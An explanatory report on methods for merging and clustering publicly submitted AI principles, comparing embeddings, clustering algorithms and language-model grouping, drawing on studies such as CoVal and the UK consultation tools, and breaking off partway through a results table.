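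Coders usually resolve their remaining differences by discussing them until they reach consensus, but the most persistent person can win such discussions. The menthol study used a firmer rule for its first cuts, removing an off-topic or redundant statement only if at least two of three researchers had independently marked it. For AI principles, organisers could merge statements only when all the coders agree, because they can easily merge a duplicate later but would struggle to notice a phrase lost in a merge.

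After merging, someone should compare each new statement with its originals. In the app study, the researchers who had attended the brainstorming did this, and others who had never seen the original statements checked that the new ones were clear. In the study of patients with an autoimmune disease, two patients helped review the shortened list for readability.

Throughout, the coders should keep a merge record, which shows where every original statement went. The researchers in the Toronto study kept theirs in a spreadsheet, noting how they had merged, edited or deleted each statement. The 2023 table is a merge record too, and a better one than most organisers publish. Its main weakness is that it tracks whole statements. A record with a row for each part would have exposed the losses. For the two statements behind "The AI should stick with facts over opinion", it might look like this:

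| Part of the original | Where it went | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "show concern for all" | Nowhere | Lost |
| "not try to inject its opinion" | Facts over opinion | A ban became a preference for facts |
| "Always stick with facts" | Facts over opinion | "Always" lost |
| "remain unbiased" | Not recorded | Another principle covers it |
| "state only proven facts" | Facts over opinion | "Only" and "proven" lost |

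A full record would also include each statement's votes in each opinion group, whether a participant or the organisers wrote it, the coders' first decisions, and the reason for the final one. For about a hundred statements, this would take perhaps an extra day or two. The coders should fill it in as they go, because a few weeks later they are unlikely to remember why they dropped a phrase.

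## Grouping statements with text embeddings

Coders can compare every pair of statements by hand only when the list is short. The 1,127 submissions of 2023 would have formed 634,501 pairs. Coders can use text embeddings to find the small share of pairs worth checking closely. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content should get similar numbers.

The procedure usually has four steps:

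1. An embedding model converts each statement into a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more.
2. Software measures how close the statements are to each other, usually by cosine similarity.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the statements into groups.
4. The organisers choose one statement to represent each group, or write a new one.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings *a* and *b* point in the same direction:

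$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96.

An embedding gives each statement a single position, so a statement that asks for both kindness and honesty falls between the two ideas. Coders should therefore split such statements before the first step, as they would when merging by hand. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, used a language model to do the splitting. In their example, a participant wanted an AI that is friendly, avoids vile responses, remembers past conversations and is always respectful, but the model's list leaves out respect.

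### Choosing a clustering algorithm

With k-means, the organisers fix the number of groups in advance. The algorithm places that many centres among the embeddings and assigns each statement to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its statements, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

With agglomerative clustering, the organisers fix a similarity threshold instead. Each statement starts in its own group, and the algorithm keeps joining the two most similar groups until no pair passes the threshold.

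Density-based clustering groups statements that lie close together. In DBSCAN, a common version, the organisers set a distance and the minimum number of statements that must lie within it to form a group. Statements in sparse areas stay ungrouped.

| Algorithm | What the organisers fix | A statement unlike any other |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Number of groups | May have to join the nearest group |
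| Agglomerative | Similarity threshold | Stays in a group of one |
| Density-based | Distance and minimum number of neighbours | Stays ungrouped |

Agglomerative clustering suits public statements best, because many of them have no duplicate. In 2023, about 49 of the 75 principles each came from a single statement. To use k-means, an organiser would have had to know in advance that there should be 75 groups, but the merging was meant to find that number. Bell and colleagues avoid k-means for this reason when they remove duplicates. Choosing too many groups leaves duplicates in place, and choosing too few forces unrelated principles together.

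Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) used k-means in *Inverse Constitutional AI* and ran into the same trade-off. They advise against setting the number of groups too low, because good principles may then be lost before anyone tests them. But with more groups, some duplicates remain and a second filter is needed to remove them.

Density-based clustering also leaves unusual statements ungrouped, but it has trouble with small groups. If the organisers require at least three statements in a dense area, a pair of duplicates stays ungrouped. If they require only two, the algorithm groups any statements connected by a chain of close neighbours.

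### Chaining

Chaining can also happen in agglomerative clustering, depending on how the algorithm measures the similarity between two groups, which is known as the linkage. Suppose statement A asks the AI to be kind, B asks it to be kind and honest, and C asks it to be honest. The threshold is 0.80, and the similarities are:

| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A–B | 0.86 |
| B–C | 0.84 |
| A–C | 0.62 |

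The algorithm joins A and B first, because they are the most similar pair. What happens to C depends on the linkage:

- **Single linkage** uses the most similar pair across the two groups. B and C have a similarity of 0.84, so C joins.
- **Average linkage** uses the average over all pairs. C's average similarity to A and B is (0.62 + 0.84)/2 = 0.73, so C stays out.
- **Complete linkage** uses the least similar pair. A and C have a similarity of only 0.62, so C stays out.

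Single linkage has grouped kindness with honesty, although A and C are clearly different ideas. In a long list, such a chain can link dozens of statements.

Average linkage avoids this, but it still assigns B to only one group. If the similarity of B and C had been 0.87 instead of 0.84, B would have joined C and left A on its own. B is about both kindness and honesty, yet a small difference in similarity would decide which of the two it is grouped under. Splitting B into separate statements before grouping removes the problem.

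In larger groups, average linkage can also add a statement that doesn't fit one of the members. A statement with a similarity of 0.88 to four members and 0.50 to a fifth has an average of just over 0.80, so it is added. Complete linkage would exclude it. Complete linkage is therefore safer if nobody will review the groups, but average linkage is reasonable if coders will.

### Setting the threshold from human judgements

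A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model can be useless for another. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared embedding similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs. For pairs that people rated as very dissimilar, most models gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but E5 models gave similarities between 0.6 and 1. With an E5 model, a threshold of 0.80 could merge statements that have little in common.

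Published thresholds can also be ambiguous. Bell and colleagues report a similarity threshold of 0.42 for one step and a "lower" threshold of 0.3 for another, in which they wanted to merge only near-identical principles. But lowering a similarity threshold merges more statements. The numbers make sense if they are distances (1 minus the similarity), which would correspond to similarities of 0.58 and 0.70. An organiser who used 0.3 as a similarity threshold would probably merge most of the list.

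Asking people which pairs are equivalent is a better way to set the threshold. Chausson and Ross (2026) did this in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, with claims from Twitter posts about the 2020 US presidential election and the 2022 football World Cup. They used a language model to list the claims in each batch of 30 tweets. Because the model processed each batch separately, it often worded the same claim differently, much as participants do when they can't see each other's statements.

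Chausson and Ross embedded the claims with all-mpnet-base-v2, an openly available model, and grouped them by average linkage. They set six thresholds, one for each of three communities of Twitter users in each of two datasets. Setting them took only 197 yes-or-no judgements, or about 33 per threshold.

They needed so few pairs because they chose them with a method called probabilistic bisection. The method starts with a range of possible thresholds and tracks how likely each one is. An annotator judges a pair in the middle of the range, and the method then updates the probabilities based on the answer, allowing for the chance that the annotator is wrong.

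For example, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00, and annotators are right 80% of the time. An annotator first judges a pair with a similarity of 0.75. If the annotator says the two claims are not equivalent, there is an 80% chance that the threshold is above 0.75. The new midpoint, with half the probability on each side, is about 0.84, so the next pair to judge is one with a similarity near 0.84.

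The method settles on a similarity threshold at which annotators are as likely to answer yes as no, so around half of the pairs at that threshold are not equivalent. That is acceptable if someone reviews the groups, but organisers who merge automatically should set the threshold higher, because a wrong merge usually does more damage than a leftover duplicate.

In the claims study, people reviewed the groups. They moved misplaced claims, split groups that were too broad, merged duplicate groups, and gave each group a single label.

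| Stage | Election | World Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Claims listed by the language model | 15,871 | 3,693 |
| Groups after clustering | 9,332 | 2,956 |
| Groups with at least five tweets | 1,022 | 442 |
| Distinct claims after manual review | 594 | 237 |

The reviewers cut the number of groups by 42% for the election and 46% for the World Cup. They also split some groups, so their merges alone would have cut the number further. The clustering therefore left many duplicates, even with thresholds tuned on human judgements. Chausson and Ross tested other parts of their system but not the clustering, so it is unclear how often it joined claims that should have been separate.

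A likely reason for the leftover duplicates is that no single threshold suits every pair. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, looked for the threshold that best separated agreeing texts from disagreeing ones. The best threshold for pairs that shared many words differed from the best for pairs that shared few by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the model and task. The test used only 80 pairs and one annotator, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Public statements with similar meanings also vary in how many words they share. "The AI must be fair and impartial" and "The AI should be fair" share most of their words, while "The AI should tell the truth" and "Ai should not lie" share few.

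Organisers of public input should not copy the study's choice to drop every group with fewer than five tweets, which removed 89% of the election groups and 85% of the World Cup ones. The cutoff made sense for Chausson and Ross because they wanted claims that recur, but in a public vote, a rule that only one person proposed can still win 95% agreement.

Some of the study's labels, such as "Joe Biden is aligned with/controlled by China", also cover more than one claim. A person could believe that Biden sympathises with China but not that China controls him. A label this broad is good enough for a catalogue of what people say online, but not for a principle used to train a model.

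### Choosing or writing a representative

After statements are grouped, each group needs a text to represent it. Three systems that produce principles or criteria for AI models represent their groups in different ways. None of them used statements that the public had voted on, so they provide indirect evidence about public input.

The simplest way is to pick a member at random, as in Inverse Constitutional AI. This method runs constitutional AI backwards. It starts with people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses and looks for principles that explain them:

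1. A language model sees a pair of responses and the one that a person preferred, and proposes principles that might explain the choice.
2. K-means groups the embeddings of the proposed principles.
3. The system draws one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, choosing a response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The system drops principles that predict people's choices badly or that rarely apply, and keeps the best of the rest.

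Findeis and colleagues tested whether the resulting constitution helped a model predict choices it had not seen. In the hardest version, they reversed people's choices, so the model had to favour responses it would normally reject. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. On the original choices, the constitution made little difference because the model already agreed with most of them.

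The fourth step tests every principle that the system draws, which makes the random draw less risky. But the system never tests the principles it doesn't draw, so it can lose the best wording in a group. Organisers of public input have votes on each wording, so they could improve on a random draw by choosing the one with the highest support.

The method also depends on what goes into the clustering. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used the original method to generate 400 principles and reduce them to 100 with k-means. When they plotted the principles for one dataset and model, a single large cluster dominated. Filtering out weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones produced a more varied set, but prediction accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, well within the margin of error. This suggests that repetitive principles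 did little harm to prediction, though accuracy does not measure fairness between the people who proposed them.

### Summarising the middle of a group

Bell and colleagues write a new principle for each group instead of choosing an existing one. They start with people's reasons for preferring one chatbot response to another and people's descriptions of the values an AI should follow. A language model turns both into short principles, which the system then groups.

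For the descriptions of values, Bell and colleagues use proportionally fair clustering, which is meant to protect minority views. If a list of *n* principles has *k* groups, any *n*/*k* principles that lie close together should have a representative near them. They chose the number of groups so that each would stand for at least three principles, which would allow up to 91 groups for 275 statements. An idea shared by three people should then get its own group, but the method doesn't protect ideas from only one or two people.

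The system then averages the embeddings in each group, and a language model summarises the five principles nearest to that average. Bell and colleagues first tried summarising whole groups, but large groups produced overly long principles that just listed the details of every member. These long principles resemble the compound ones that the 2023 team made by joining statements with "and".

Using only the five principles nearest the centre keeps the summary short, but the rest of the group then has no effect on the wording. In a group of 20, the other 15 are the most likely to contain an unusual condition or exception, so a coder should read them before accepting the summary.

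To choose the final principles, the system ranks the groups from people's descriptions by how close together their members are, which it uses as a rough sign of consensus. This measure is weak because ten people who repeat a stock phrase form a tighter group than ten who describe the same worry in their own words. Bell and colleagues warn that the scores are not valid expressions of support, since the people involved have never seen the resulting principles.

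In a survey of 51 people, 41 preferred the resulting ten-principle constitution to one made with Inverse Constitutional AI. But unlike the other, the new constitution also drew on people's descriptions of their values, so the survey can't show whether the summaries helped. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and had no significant preference for either set.

### Selecting a varied set

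*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) skips the grouping and selects statements that differ from each other. Its method, first released as Auto-Rubric, produces criteria for judging chatbot responses. A language model proposes criteria to explain each human preference and revises them until they predict it correctly or ten rounds have passed. The system then chooses a core set from all the criteria.

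It does so with a measure called the coding rate, which is higher when the embeddings in a set point in more varied directions:

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^{\top}E\right)$$

Here *R* is the set of criteria, |*R*| is its size, *E* is a table with their embeddings as columns, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. If each embedding has a length of 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of about 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion (similarity 0) raises the rate by 0.29. Adding one with a similarity of 0.90 instead raises it by only 0.07, and adding an exact copy doesn't raise it at all.

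The system repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most, and stops when the gain becomes too small. It works through the preferences in batches of ten, and ends the whole process after two batches in a row add almost nothing. In the main experiment, this happened after 70 preferences, with about 60 criteria. The system then grouped the criteria under five broad headings.

Selecting criteria by coding rate worked better than selecting them at random. A model using the criteria selected by coding rate scored 82.3% on RewardBench2, a test of how well models judge responses, compared with 79.1% for a random selection. On another test, RM-Bench, the scores were 88.1% and 86.8%. The advantage over Inverse Constitutional AI was less consistent. Averaged over four tests, Xie and colleagues' criteria led to higher scores with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (86.3% against 83.5%) but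 lower ones with the 14-billion-parameter model (84.6% against 85.6%).

For public statements, this approach has two drawbacks. It favours the statements most unlike the rest, so it is likely to select an eccentric one early. Xie and colleagues avoid much of this problem by checking that each criterion predicts a preference, and organisers could similarly require a minimum level of support in the vote. The method also drops statements without recording which selected statement covers them. Organisers who want a record of the merges would have to match each dropped statement to its nearest selected one afterwards.

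### Opposite statements can look alike

All of these methods assume that people who write statements with similar embeddings want similar things. This assumption often fails when one statement contradicts another. "The AI should give its opinion" and "The AI should not give its opinion" can have similar embeddings because they share a topic and nearly all their words, and both topic and wording strongly influence embeddings.

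Cao tested how often ten embedding models place a sentence closer to its own negation than to a sentence with a similar meaning. The test used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, and software negated one sentence in each pair. The negation was closer about 23% of the time for pairs rated at least 0.8 out of 1, and 52% of the time for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one example, eight of nine embedding models put "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to its negation than to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the ninth gave a tie. One model's similarities were 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase, so a threshold of 0.90 would have merged the sentence with its negation but not with its paraphrase.

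*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) reports a harder test using opinions from Polis and two other sources. For each of 875 opinions, a language model wrote one version with the same view in different words and another with the opposite view in similar words. An embedding model passed if it put the version with the same view closer to the original.

| Embedding model | Correct on the hard test | Correct on real preferences |
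|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 65.2% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 60.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 57.8% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 6.3% | 59.2% |

The last column shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two statements a participant would prefer, by picking the one closer to the participant's own text. Guessing would give 50%. Embeddings contain some information about people's views, because people who agree often use similar words in ordinary discussion. The hard test removes that link between agreement and wording, so it shows how bad the problem can get, not how often it occurs.

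Chausson and Ross grouped their claims with all-mpnet-base-v2, the model that scored 8.2%. Their dataset included both "Trump won the election" and "Trump lost the election". They used a separate threshold for each political community, which suggests that they also clustered each community separately. That would have kept many such opposites apart.

Software that removes duplicates automatically can hide this failure. Frias tested a filter in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, which by default treats texts with a similarity above 0.95 as redundant. When two texts disagreed, the filter dropped one of them 20% to 90% of the time. Selecting statements by coding rate has the same weakness, because a statement with a similarity of 0.95 to one already in the set adds almost nothing to the rate, even if it means the opposite.

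For public AI principles, the risk of merging contradictory statements depends on the order of the steps. At the 2023 cutoff of about 85% agreement, two contradictory statements could both pass only if at least 70% of people agreed with both, assuming the same people voted on each. Selecting statements by consensus before clustering therefore removes most direct contradictions. Organisers who cluster all the submissions first could merge a popular rule with its opposite.

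### What stance-aware embeddings change

Researchers have tried to build embeddings that respond more to the view a text expresses and less to its wording. Blair and colleagues describe the difference in similarity between two candidate statements, *p* and *n*, and an original statement *a*, as the sum of two parts:

$$s(a,p) - s(a,n) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

Here *p* is the statement that shares the original's view, Δ<sub>S</sub> is the part due to the view, and Δ<sub>T</sub> is the part due to style and wording. Cosine similarity weights both parts equally. If Δ<sub>S</sub> is 0.10 and Δ<sub>T</sub> is −0.15, the total is −0.05, so the statement with the opposite view looks closer to the original. Halving the weight of Δ<sub>T</sub> would raise the total to +0.025, and *p* would correctly look closer.

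Blair and colleagues train an embedding model to give more weight to view than to wording, using artificial examples in which similarly worded statements disagree and differently worded ones agree. This significantly improved results on the hard test and on people's real preferences. In their example, the original statement says that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Before training, its similarity was 0.87 to a statement with the opposite view and 0.82 to one that shared its view. After training, these were 0.79 and 0.81. The statement that shares its view now ranks higher, but the gap is so small that a threshold would still have trouble separating the two.

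They got better results by keeping the embedding model unchanged and using votes on the topic to learn which directions in the embeddings reflect people's views. In the same example, the similarities became −0.74 for the opposite statement and 0.99 for the one that shared the original's view. Organisers who merge statements after a Polis vote already have the votes needed for this.

However, embeddings like these measure whether the same people would support two statements, not whether the statements call for the same thing. The statement that scored 0.99 calls for secular legislation but doesn't say that the thing in question should be legal. In a conversation with as little disagreement as the one in 2023, most people who support honesty also support safety, so a model trained on their votes could place those two ideas close together. Stance-aware embeddings are therefore better for blocking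 merges than for proposing them.

Other approaches also have limits. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) trained embeddings on arguments for and against controversial claims and found them more useful for studying opinions. But Blair and colleagues found that this approach did not work well for predicting which statements people would support. Cao leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives more weight to the numbers in each embedding that best separate negations from paraphrases. This significantly improved the handling of negation, but Cao recommends keeping the original embeddings for tasks that depend on topic.

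*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training that pushes a sentence away from its negation but pulls it towards a hedged version. "I will go to school" should end up closer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school". This helps with contradictions, but it could increase the risk of grouping a strict rule with a weaker one. For example, "The AI should always tell the truth" and "The AI should usually tell the truth" would move closer together, although the second permits some lies.

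Embeddings are safest when used to propose pairs for someone to check. Organisers can set a low similarity threshold with an ordinary embedding model, so that they miss few real duplicates, and use a stance-aware model to flag pairs that may contradict each other. A coder or a language model can then read both statements in each pair and decide whether to merge them.

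## Grouping statements with a language model

An embedding model converts each statement to numbers without seeing the others. A language model can read two statements side by side, so it has a better chance of noticing that one contains a "not". Organisers can use it to check the pairs that embeddings propose, or to do the grouping itself. There are four main designs:

| Design | What the model does | Calls for 275 statements |
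|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Judges whether two statements ask for the same behaviour | 37,675 for every pair, or at most 2,750 for each statement's ten nearest neighbours |
| Assignment | Adds each statement to an existing group or starts a new one | 275 |
| Condensation | Lists the ideas in each batch, then merges the lists | 7 with batches of 50, and up to 275 more to match statements to the final list |
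| Clarification | Splits and rewrites each statement before software clusters them | 275, or about 550 if splitting and rewriting are separate |

Cost hardly matters for a list this short. The 275 statements come to a few thousand words, so a current model can also read all of them in one call. The choice depends more on which errors the organisers can tolerate.

### Judging pairs

In the pairwise design, the model checks for mutual entailment, meaning that each statement must be true if the other is. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used this to count how many different claims language models make about a topic. They broke the models' responses into 70 million claims and grouped them as follows:

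1. An embedding model finds the earlier claims most similar to a new one.
2. A small model trained to recognise entailment checks the new claim against each of these, in both directions.
3. The new claim joins the group that contains its best match. If nothing matches, it starts a group.
4. Density-based clustering breaks up any group with more than 100 claims.

The entailment check is meant to separate a sentence from its negation, which embeddings often fail to do. Wright and colleagues also grouped the claims by similarity alone and had a language model rate both sets of groups. The groups scored 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion with entailment and 3.48 without it. But 13.8% of the ungrouped claims that the model checked should have been in a group when entailment was used, compared with 0.4% for similarity alone. They didn't tune the similarity method much, so the real gap may be smaller.

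For AI principles this is a good tradeoff, because wrong merges are the bigger danger. But the cohesion score is lenient. A group gets the maximum score if all its members share at least one piece of information, so "The AI should be kind" and "The AI should be kind and honest" would qualify.

Organisers can set a stricter test by asking a general-purpose model, as they ask human coders, to write a plausible chatbot response that breaks only one of the two statements. If it succeeds, a coder can read the response and decide whether the difference matters. The response must be plausible because a capable model can probably invent a far-fetched case that separates almost any two sentences.

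Checking every pair can produce worse groups than checking only near neighbours, because most pairs are unrelated and even a low error rate adds up. If the model wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs, checking all 37,675 pairs would produce about 375 false matches. The 2023 team's merge table contains 53 merged pairs. Since one false match is enough to join two groups in the method above, a few hundred would ruin the result. An embedding search removes most of the unrelated pairs before the model checks them.

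### Adding each statement to an existing list

In the assignment design, the model compares each new statement with the existing groups. This suits live processes, where people are still submitting statements.

The best documented example is a 2023 study of 500 Americans by the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit that works on human values and AI. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes how a chatbot interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should answer a contentious question, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about abortion. The chatbot then turned the person's answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

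The list makes it easier to tell whether two people mean the same thing. Two people who both value honesty might get different cards, one about admitting doubts and limits in the evidence and the other about phrasing things precisely and inviting the other person to respond. A Polis statement such as "The AI should be honest" would not show this difference.

The study merged cards as they came in. It kept a pool of "canonical" cards, which started empty. When the chatbot finished a new card, software searched the pool for similar ones using embeddings, and a language model decided whether any of them was the same value. It could merge two cards only if all four of these conditions held:

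- Someone following one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
- The author of one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
- The cards had roughly the same level of detail.
- The authors would see any difference as an oversight, and would agree to correct both cards.

These rules are stricter than any the 2023 constitution team reported. The third rule blocks most merges of a specific statement into a broad one. The fourth treats a difference as real unless both statements' authors would call it a mistake, though the model had to guess what they would say.

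If the model found a match, the participant saw the canonical card and said how well it represented them. Otherwise, their own card went into the pool. About 97% of participants produced a card, and the final pool had 85 cards, so each canonical card represented between five and six people on average.

Participants voted only on canonical cards, so no votes had to be combined. They read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most voters agreed, Klingefjord and colleagues recorded a link from the first value to the second. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, says that only 2 of 71 candidate links were dropped because voters disagreed about the direction. The researchers chose the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. It favours values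 that people judged wiser than other highly ranked values. The number of people who had expressed a value did not directly affect its rank.

This avoids the main problem of merging after a vote, since every vote belongs to a wording that the voter saw. However, the study keeps the first wording of a value and discards later ones, even if they are better. A card that joins the pool late also has fewer people left to vote on it, like a late statement in Polis.

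Ninety-five percent of participants said their deduplicated card represented them well, but those with a matching card don't seem to have seen their own version first, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Some content was also lost before the merging began. In the one full interview the paper prints, a participant accepted a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, on the condition that it apply "only with fellow Christians". The participant had explained that encouraging people of other religions would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot thanked them for submitting the value, but the printed card omits the restriction. There may be good reasons not to train a chatbot on that restriction, but in that case someone should reject it openly. Omitting it makes the participant appear to support a rule they had explicitly opposed.

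The study gave each person one card, whereas *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) describes a survey platform that lets one response join several groups. This suits public statements better because many contain more than one idea. GPT-4o first adds the response to every existing group that fits, then creates new groups for any ideas left over. The platform makes two calls per response, or one for the first, so 275 statements would take 549 calls.

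The groups produced by any assignment method depend on the order in which statements arrive. Suppose three people ask for an AI that is kind, one that is honest, and one that is kind and honest. If the combined statement comes first, the model may put the other two in its group, leaving only one group. If it comes last, kindness and honesty already have separate groups. Organisers who already have the full list can process it in several orders and compare the results, but in a live process the statements arrive in only one order.

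### Listing ideas in batches

In condensation, the model lists the ideas in each batch of responses, then merges the lists to cover the whole collection. *A Large Language Model Approach to Educational Survey Feedback Analysis* (2023) used this method on 625 student comments because the model could read only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. When it merged two themes, it added their comment counts together, so comments that fell under both were counted twice. If 40 comments praise the lectures and 30 praise the lecturer, and 10 of them praise both, the sum is 70, but there are only 60 comments.

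Government departments now use condensation for public consultations. ThemeFinder is an open-source package from the UK government's Incubator for AI. According to its PyPI page, it labels the sentiment of each response, lists themes batch by batch, combines those that overlap, and standardises the descriptions. It then matches every response to the final themes. An optional step reduces the list to a target number. Like k-means, this step can merge unrelated ideas if the target is too low.

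The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a more careful version. Several model "analysts" read the same responses independently. The tool shuffles the responses separately for each analyst and divides them into batches. It then merges the many duplicate themes the analysts produce and writes a comment justifying each decision. The repetition is deliberate, since one analyst may find an idea that another misses. The department found that this improved the themes, and that using only language models worked better than combining them with older machine-learning methods.

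When CAT worked separately from human analysts, it found about 75% of the themes they found. In live consultations the figure was 90%, but the reviewers started from CAT's list, which probably made them more likely to accept it. Both figures describe the final list, so they don't show whether CAT never found the missing themes or lost them during merging.

Rare ideas are especially easy to lose. The 2023 survey method defined themes as ideas that several students expressed. If an organiser applies that rule to 275 statements in six batches, an idea with three supporters has a better than even chance of being split across three batches. Each batch would then contain it only once, and the model might leave it out every time. CAT addresses this with a separate list of rare themes, called "golden insights". In the live consultations, the final lists had 749 of these and 480 main themes. Organisers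 of public input should keep such a list too.

Human review helps, but people tend to review the themes they are given rather than look for missing ones. With Consult, the Incubator for AI's application built on ThemeFinder, the policy team can add, edit or remove themes before the tool matches responses to them. In the incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers a consultation on disability benefits, reviewers marked 4.5% of the responses they checked as making a substantive point that none of the approved themes covered. The incubator considers this reassuring, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the most common themes. But if the same rate holds for all 70,738 responses, about 3,200 of them made such a point, and some of these presumably contained ideas that nobody else had.

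Models sometimes merge too little. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), experts judged a model's themes to be strong overall but too fragmented, and suggested making one theme part of another. Whether a model merges too much or too little probably depends on the prompt as much as on the model, so organisers should specify the level of detail they want and give examples.

Statements on the same theme can propose opposite rules, so even a good list of themes can't be used directly as a list of principles. For example, "Whether the AI should give opinions" is a good theme for a report to a minister, who can read both sides, but merging the statements under it would combine opposite rules. CAT can list themes separately for people who agree and disagree with a proposal, which reduces this problem. In general, though, condensation is best for getting an overview of a long list,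 and organisers should check pairs of statements within each theme before merging any.

### Splitting and clarifying statements first

Some consultations collect whole paragraphs, which may contain several proposals along with complaints and anecdotes. In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) tested whether cleaning up such texts leads to better groups. They used responses to the Grand Débat National, France's 2019 national consultation after the Yellow Vest protests.

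Five annotators with a background in political science split 1,231 contributions into 2,285 units, each about one topic. They also marked which parts were proposals, observations or justifications. A language model then rewrote each unit so that it made sense on its own, and the annotators corrected the result. The rewriting also removed differences in style, which Lequeu and colleagues wanted partly for fairness, since how clearly people write is related to their social background.

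They then used density-based clustering to group the original contributions, the split units and the rewritten units. Rewriting raised the average silhouette score from 0.46 to 0.59. This score compares each text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, and its best value is 1. Part of the gain may be superficial, because texts in the same style tend to have more similar embeddings whether or not they agree.

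A second test addresses this concern. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, saw two pairs of texts, each pair from the same group under one of the methods, and picked the more coherent pair:

| Comparison | Preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original contributions or split units | Split units | 84% |
| Split units or rewritten units | Rewritten units | 91% |
| Split units, grouped by their original or rewritten text | Grouped by rewritten text | 90% |

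The last row is the most convincing because the judge was given only original wording in both cases. The rewriting had changed which units were grouped together, and the new groups looked better. But the judge was a model, and it assessed whether two texts shared a specific theme, not whether they expressed the same request. It was also given only texts from the same group, so the test can't detect duplicates in different groups.

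The rewriting also introduced a serious error. Lequeu and colleagues examined 100 rewrites from four models that annotators had to correct. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion that the citizen never expressed, often a justification for their proposal, even though the prompt had told the models not to add anything.

A much smaller model, Gemma-2-9b, added content in only 2% of cases after training on the annotators' corrections, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1. Its most common remaining error, at 12%, was misunderstanding a unit, mostly by oversimplifying it. Lequeu and colleagues consider this error less worrying than invented content, but it may be nearly as bad for AI principles, because losing a condition can turn "give your opinion if the user asks" into "give your opinion".

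Most Polis statements are too short to need much clarifying. Organisers can use a model to split the compound ones and group the rewritten versions, while keeping the original words for every other purpose. If they use the rewritten text only to find groups, a reason the model invented can't end up in the constitution and can at worst put a statement in the wrong group.

### How OpenAI reduced crowd-written criteria

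*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026, goes beyond grouping to produce a short final list. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each ranked four chatbot responses to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

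After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, or roughly 15 per prompt. They published all of these as CoVal-full. To make a shorter version, CoVal-core, they used language models and human review in three steps:

1. Rewrite every criterion as something the response should do or respect, so that all the ratings are positive.
2. Merge criteria that mean the same thing, "while adjusting their scores".
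3. Keep up to four of the highest-rated criteria that are compatible and don't repeat each other.

The first step is useful for public statements too. "The AI should tell the truth" and "Ai should not lie" look more alike once both are written as positive instructions. But reversing a criterion can change its meaning. Someone who gives a negative rating to "take a clear, one-sided stance" may want a balanced answer or a clear stance with some caveats.

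Hitzig and colleagues don't say how they adjusted the scores in the second step, and the method could determine which criteria survive. Suppose 16 people give one criterion an average of 6, and another person writes a near-copy and rates it 10. A simple average of the two scores is 8, while an average over all 17 people is 6.2. A criterion rated 7 would lose to the merged one under the first method and beat it under the second. The formula they give for CoVal-full multiplies each average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same rating from a single person.

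A published example shows how much the wording can change. The prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. One participant wanted the response to cover the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion". Another wanted both sides so that users could reach their own. CoVal-core has one criterion on this, that the response should give pros and cons that let the user form a conclusion. It keeps what the two participants agreed on but follows the second on who should draw the conclusion. A third participant's condition, that the response should stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming, is missing.

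Despite such losses, the short version predicted people's preferences about as well as the full one. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. The researchers scored the same responses with each version of the criteria and checked how often the scores put two responses in the same order as the crowd did:

| Responses | CoVal-full | CoVal-core |
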